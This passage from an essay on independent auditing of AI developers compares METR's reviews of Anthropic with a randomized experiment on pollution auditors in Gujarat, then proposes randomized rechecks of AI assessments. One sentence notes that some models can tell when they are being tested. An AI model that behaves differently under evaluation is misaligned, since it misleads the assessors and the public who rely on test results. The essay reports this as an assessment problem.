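METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free access to the company's models, mostly to analyse data. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR works from a shared building that also hosts some AI company staff. It also discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and an accountant with such ties might have to refuse an audit.

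Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers of its risk reports from having a financial interest in the company or a family or romantic relationship with anyone there, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. The rules don't address a reviewer's wish to be invited back. METR openly criticised the February report, but Anthropic still invited it inside, and METR's November finding was less favourable to Anthropic than the company's public statement in August. METR's record so far is better than its critics' argument would predict, although it covers less than a year with one company.

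### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much it matters who picks and pays an assessor comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required certain plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution each year and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

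They randomly chose 233 of the plants for the new system, and the other 240 carried on as before.

| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed fee |
| Rechecks | None that affected the auditor | Other technicians repeated some of the measurements |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus for accurate readings, in the second year |

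Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke). Independent technicians took their own measurements and found that 59% exceeded it. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely plants' emissions vary). Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

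The Gujarat experiment introduced random assignment, central payment, rechecks and bonuses together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. This matters for AI because the arrangements in late 2026 include only some of these changes. METR refuses payment, which removes one of the pressures that Gujarat's auditors faced. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their assessors, and nobody outside the companies can repeat the measurements they redact.

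Some of the package would be hard to copy. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many competing auditors, so a plant couldn't predict which auditor it would get. There are only a few frontier developers and a few organisations able to assess them, and METR already works inside two of the companies. Smokestack readings also have an agreed method and a legal limit. METR's estimate of the same company's progress can run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions, so a different answer from a second assessor wouldn't necessarily show that anyone had lied. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, a problem that doesn't arise with smokestacks.

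The regulator in Gujarat could punish a plant after a truthful report, but an AI assessor's finding may have no such consequence, since crossing Anthropic's research threshold didn't oblige the company to stop. The European Commission can act on an assessor's findings, and California can act if they show that a developer broke its own framework or misled the public.

Rechecking would be easier to adopt than random assignment. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told TechCrunch that both access and repeatable tests matter. A public body could pay a second team to redo a randomly chosen part of each assessment, with the same access as the first team and the right to see everything the developer had redacted. The public still would not see the evidence, but the first team would know that another team might review it.
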